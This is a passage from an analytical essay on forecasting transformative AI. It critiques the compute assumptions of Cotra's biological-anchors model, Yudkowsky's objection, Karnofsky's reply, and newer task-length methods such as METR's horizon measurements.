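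Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet. The compute required had halved every 16 months, so algorithms had become about 68% more efficient each year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, reasoning that researchers could not aim at it directly as they could at a narrow benchmark, and that it might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

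Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task for which researchers had already found most of the large reductions in compute, while more remained to be found at the frontier. So the largest error in the best-known brain-based forecast came from the choice of a reference task, though that task was used to measure algorithmic progress and was unrelated to brains. Overheads measured on new tasks have the same problem, since they may grow quickly as methods improve.

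An error in the growth rate compounds over time. The gap between tripling each year and growing by 30% widens by a factor of 2.3 annually. After six years it is a factor of about 150, which is smaller than the effect of a 1,000-fold overhead on any anchor that responds to overhead. After about fifteen years it reaches 250,000, the factor by which that overhead lowers a neural-network anchor. Cotra's median was thirty years away, about twice that long.

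The medium-horizon anchor requires 3e34 FLOP, which becomes affordable in about 2049 at 2.5-fold growth. Raising growth to 10.7-fold moves that date to 2031, 18 years earlier. Keeping 2.5-fold growth and applying an overhead of 1,000 moves it to 2035, 14 years earlier. Making both corrections moves it to 2026, which is 23 years earlier rather than 32, because each correction reduces the number of years the other can save.

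### How much the corrected model proves

When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, it predicted full automation of the economy in about 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the framework was sound apart from its inputs. But Crox had also changed the training requirement. The faster growth alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. For the training requirement, Crox guessed that AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and worked upward from there to the compute for doing all of them. This cut the requirement from 1e36 to about 2e32 FLOP and, without the faster growth, moved the date to 2032. Together, the changes gave late 2028, and allowing for slower growth in spending and a range of scenarios gave an average of 2030.

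So the lower requirement contributed about as much to the new date as faster growth did, and it was based on a guess about what current systems can do rather than evidence about the brain. Other guesses are easy to defend because nobody has a good way to count the tasks in AI research, and a system that helps with many of them may complete very few by itself.

The record since 2020 has tested the model's assumptions about money, hardware and algorithms, but it has only ruled out the lowest values for the compute requirement. The corrected model agrees with current opinion about when transformative AI will arrive, but transformative AI doesn't exist yet, so there is no actual arrival date to check the model against.

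Alexander defends the anchors by noting that the extreme ones cancel, so removing all but the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the median. He is right, but this means the median depends almost entirely on one anchor, and the others make the forecast look better supported than it is. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each is off by a modest amount. Five independent guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, typically give a result that is wrong by a factor of about five. But the horizon length alone could be wrong by four orders of magnitude, and careful guesses for the other quantities can't correct an error that large.

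The forecast was also too confident. It gave less than a 10% probability to dates as early as today's typical estimate. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, attributed this overconfidence to using single values for hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency instead of ranges. If Cotra had used a range for algorithmic progress that included efficiency tripling each year, her model would have given much more probability to the years around 2030.

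The framework doesn't fit well with the large gains developers have made since 2024 by letting models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. This uses more compute when the model runs, without a matching increase in training. Alexander considers the effect too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude, and long reasoning does soon become expensive. But it matters for the choice of reference tasks, because a machine with time to spare can run a smaller network for longer, as the olympiad systems do, and so doesn't need brain-equivalent compute per second. Surgery and driving don't allow this exchange, but an hour's delay matters little for a proof or a computer program, so the size of network those jobs need depends partly on price.

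### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, rejected the whole method in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that the brain and an AI system would work differently, and saw no reason why the amount of compute one needs should indicate how much the other needs. Nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts, roughly the power the brain uses. He also expected a change of approach that no smooth trend in algorithms would capture, like the one that made it possible to buy a working aeroplane in 1920 when no amount of money would have bought one in 1900.

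In terms of overhead, Yudkowsky argues that k could be almost anything for a method nobody has found yet. He could be right, since k is 1e15 for mental multiplication. His objection is strongest against forecasts that use the economic rule, because they need a value of k for jobs that no machine does. It is weaker against the every-task rule if Christiano is right that the brain comes close to the best possible method for at least one of its tasks, because that would limit how far any new method could lower the requirement.

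Karnofsky replied that he used Cotra's work to set bounds, not to pick a year. Training one enormous network with familiar methods is a brute-force approach, so the year when it becomes affordable is a rough upper limit for the median. A better method could only bring the date forward. On this reading, Yudkowsky's objection is a reason to expect AI sooner, as he himself concluded, and the brain's compute is still useful evidence. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky called Cotra's forecast the most informative one he knew of, with caveats about its many assumptions.

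The reply works for someone deciding whether transformative AI is likely this century. It doesn't help much with choosing tasks, because a bound should use the most demanding list, which leads back to the every-task rule. A forecaster who wants a central estimate has to say how far below the bound it lies. History gives a reason not to set it too far below. If automating any one of many different tasks were enough to transform the economy, such transformations should have happened often, but they have been very rare.

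No change of approach like the one Yudkowsky described has happened so far. Deep learning improved faster than Cotra expected, using the methods she had assumed. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if those methods were slow, people would find others before 2050, so transformative AI would arrive earlier than she forecast in either case. Alexander thinks this argument has held up.

### Forecasts that leave out the brain

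Some newer methods keep Cotra's forecast of how much compute will be affordable but replace her brain-based estimate of how much is needed. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* starts from the length of text a model can write before a trained judge can distinguish it from human writing. As a language model improves, each word gives the judge less evidence, so the judge needs a longer text. The method then uses scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction errors to its training compute, to estimate the compute needed for any target length, such as that of a scientific paper.

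Forecasters still have to choose a task, because they have to choose the length and kind of text. This test is also stricter than most jobs, because a judge can use any difference, including quirks of style that don't affect whether the science is correct. In that respect it resembles an every-task rule for writing, and its compute estimate is likely to be too high for a model that only has to be useful.

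Other forecasters give compute requirements a minor role and extrapolate what AI systems can do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks how long the tasks that models can complete would take a skilled person. Its members guessed that AI would start to seriously speed up its own development once it could complete tasks that take a person between a few weeks and a few months, though they warn that measured lengths may not match real work. In May 2026 the evaluation organisation METR put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. The AI Futures Project had estimated in April that the length doubles about every four months. At that rate, going from 16 hours to three working weeks (120 hours) would take about three doublings, or a year, and going from 16 hours to three working months (about 500 hours) would take about five, or 20 months.

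The formula that converts overheads into years also works here, with task length in place of compute. A fourfold difference in the threshold moves the forecast date by about eight months. But the forecast is only as reliable as the trend, and METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

This kind of task length is different from Cotra's horizon length, which is the amount of experience in one data point during training. Alexander argues that her short-horizon anchor has failed, since models can already do tasks that take people seconds and haven't transformed anything. But language models learned mostly by predicting the next word, which is about as short as a training horizon gets, and they now complete tasks that take people hours. That is some evidence for short training horizons, and so for lower compute requirements, even if the later stages of training use longer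 tasks.

The AI Futures Project also considers how much AI speeds up programmers and how fast AI companies' revenue grows. Speeding up programmers bears directly on the research threshold, although it doesn't shorten the wait for experiments. Revenue covers every task that customers will pay for and weights each by its price, which is close to what the economic rule requires. But revenue gives no information about jobs that AI can't yet do, and it can rise because companies are trying AI before they know whether it helps.

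None of these measures requires an estimate of the brain's computation, but each depends on a sample of tasks. METR's sample is mostly software tasks, which suit language models and are easy to score. A forecaster who expects AI research to be automated first can extrapolate from it directly. One who thinks the economy also needs machines that can see and handle objects would need a similar record for physical work, where the trend could be much slower.
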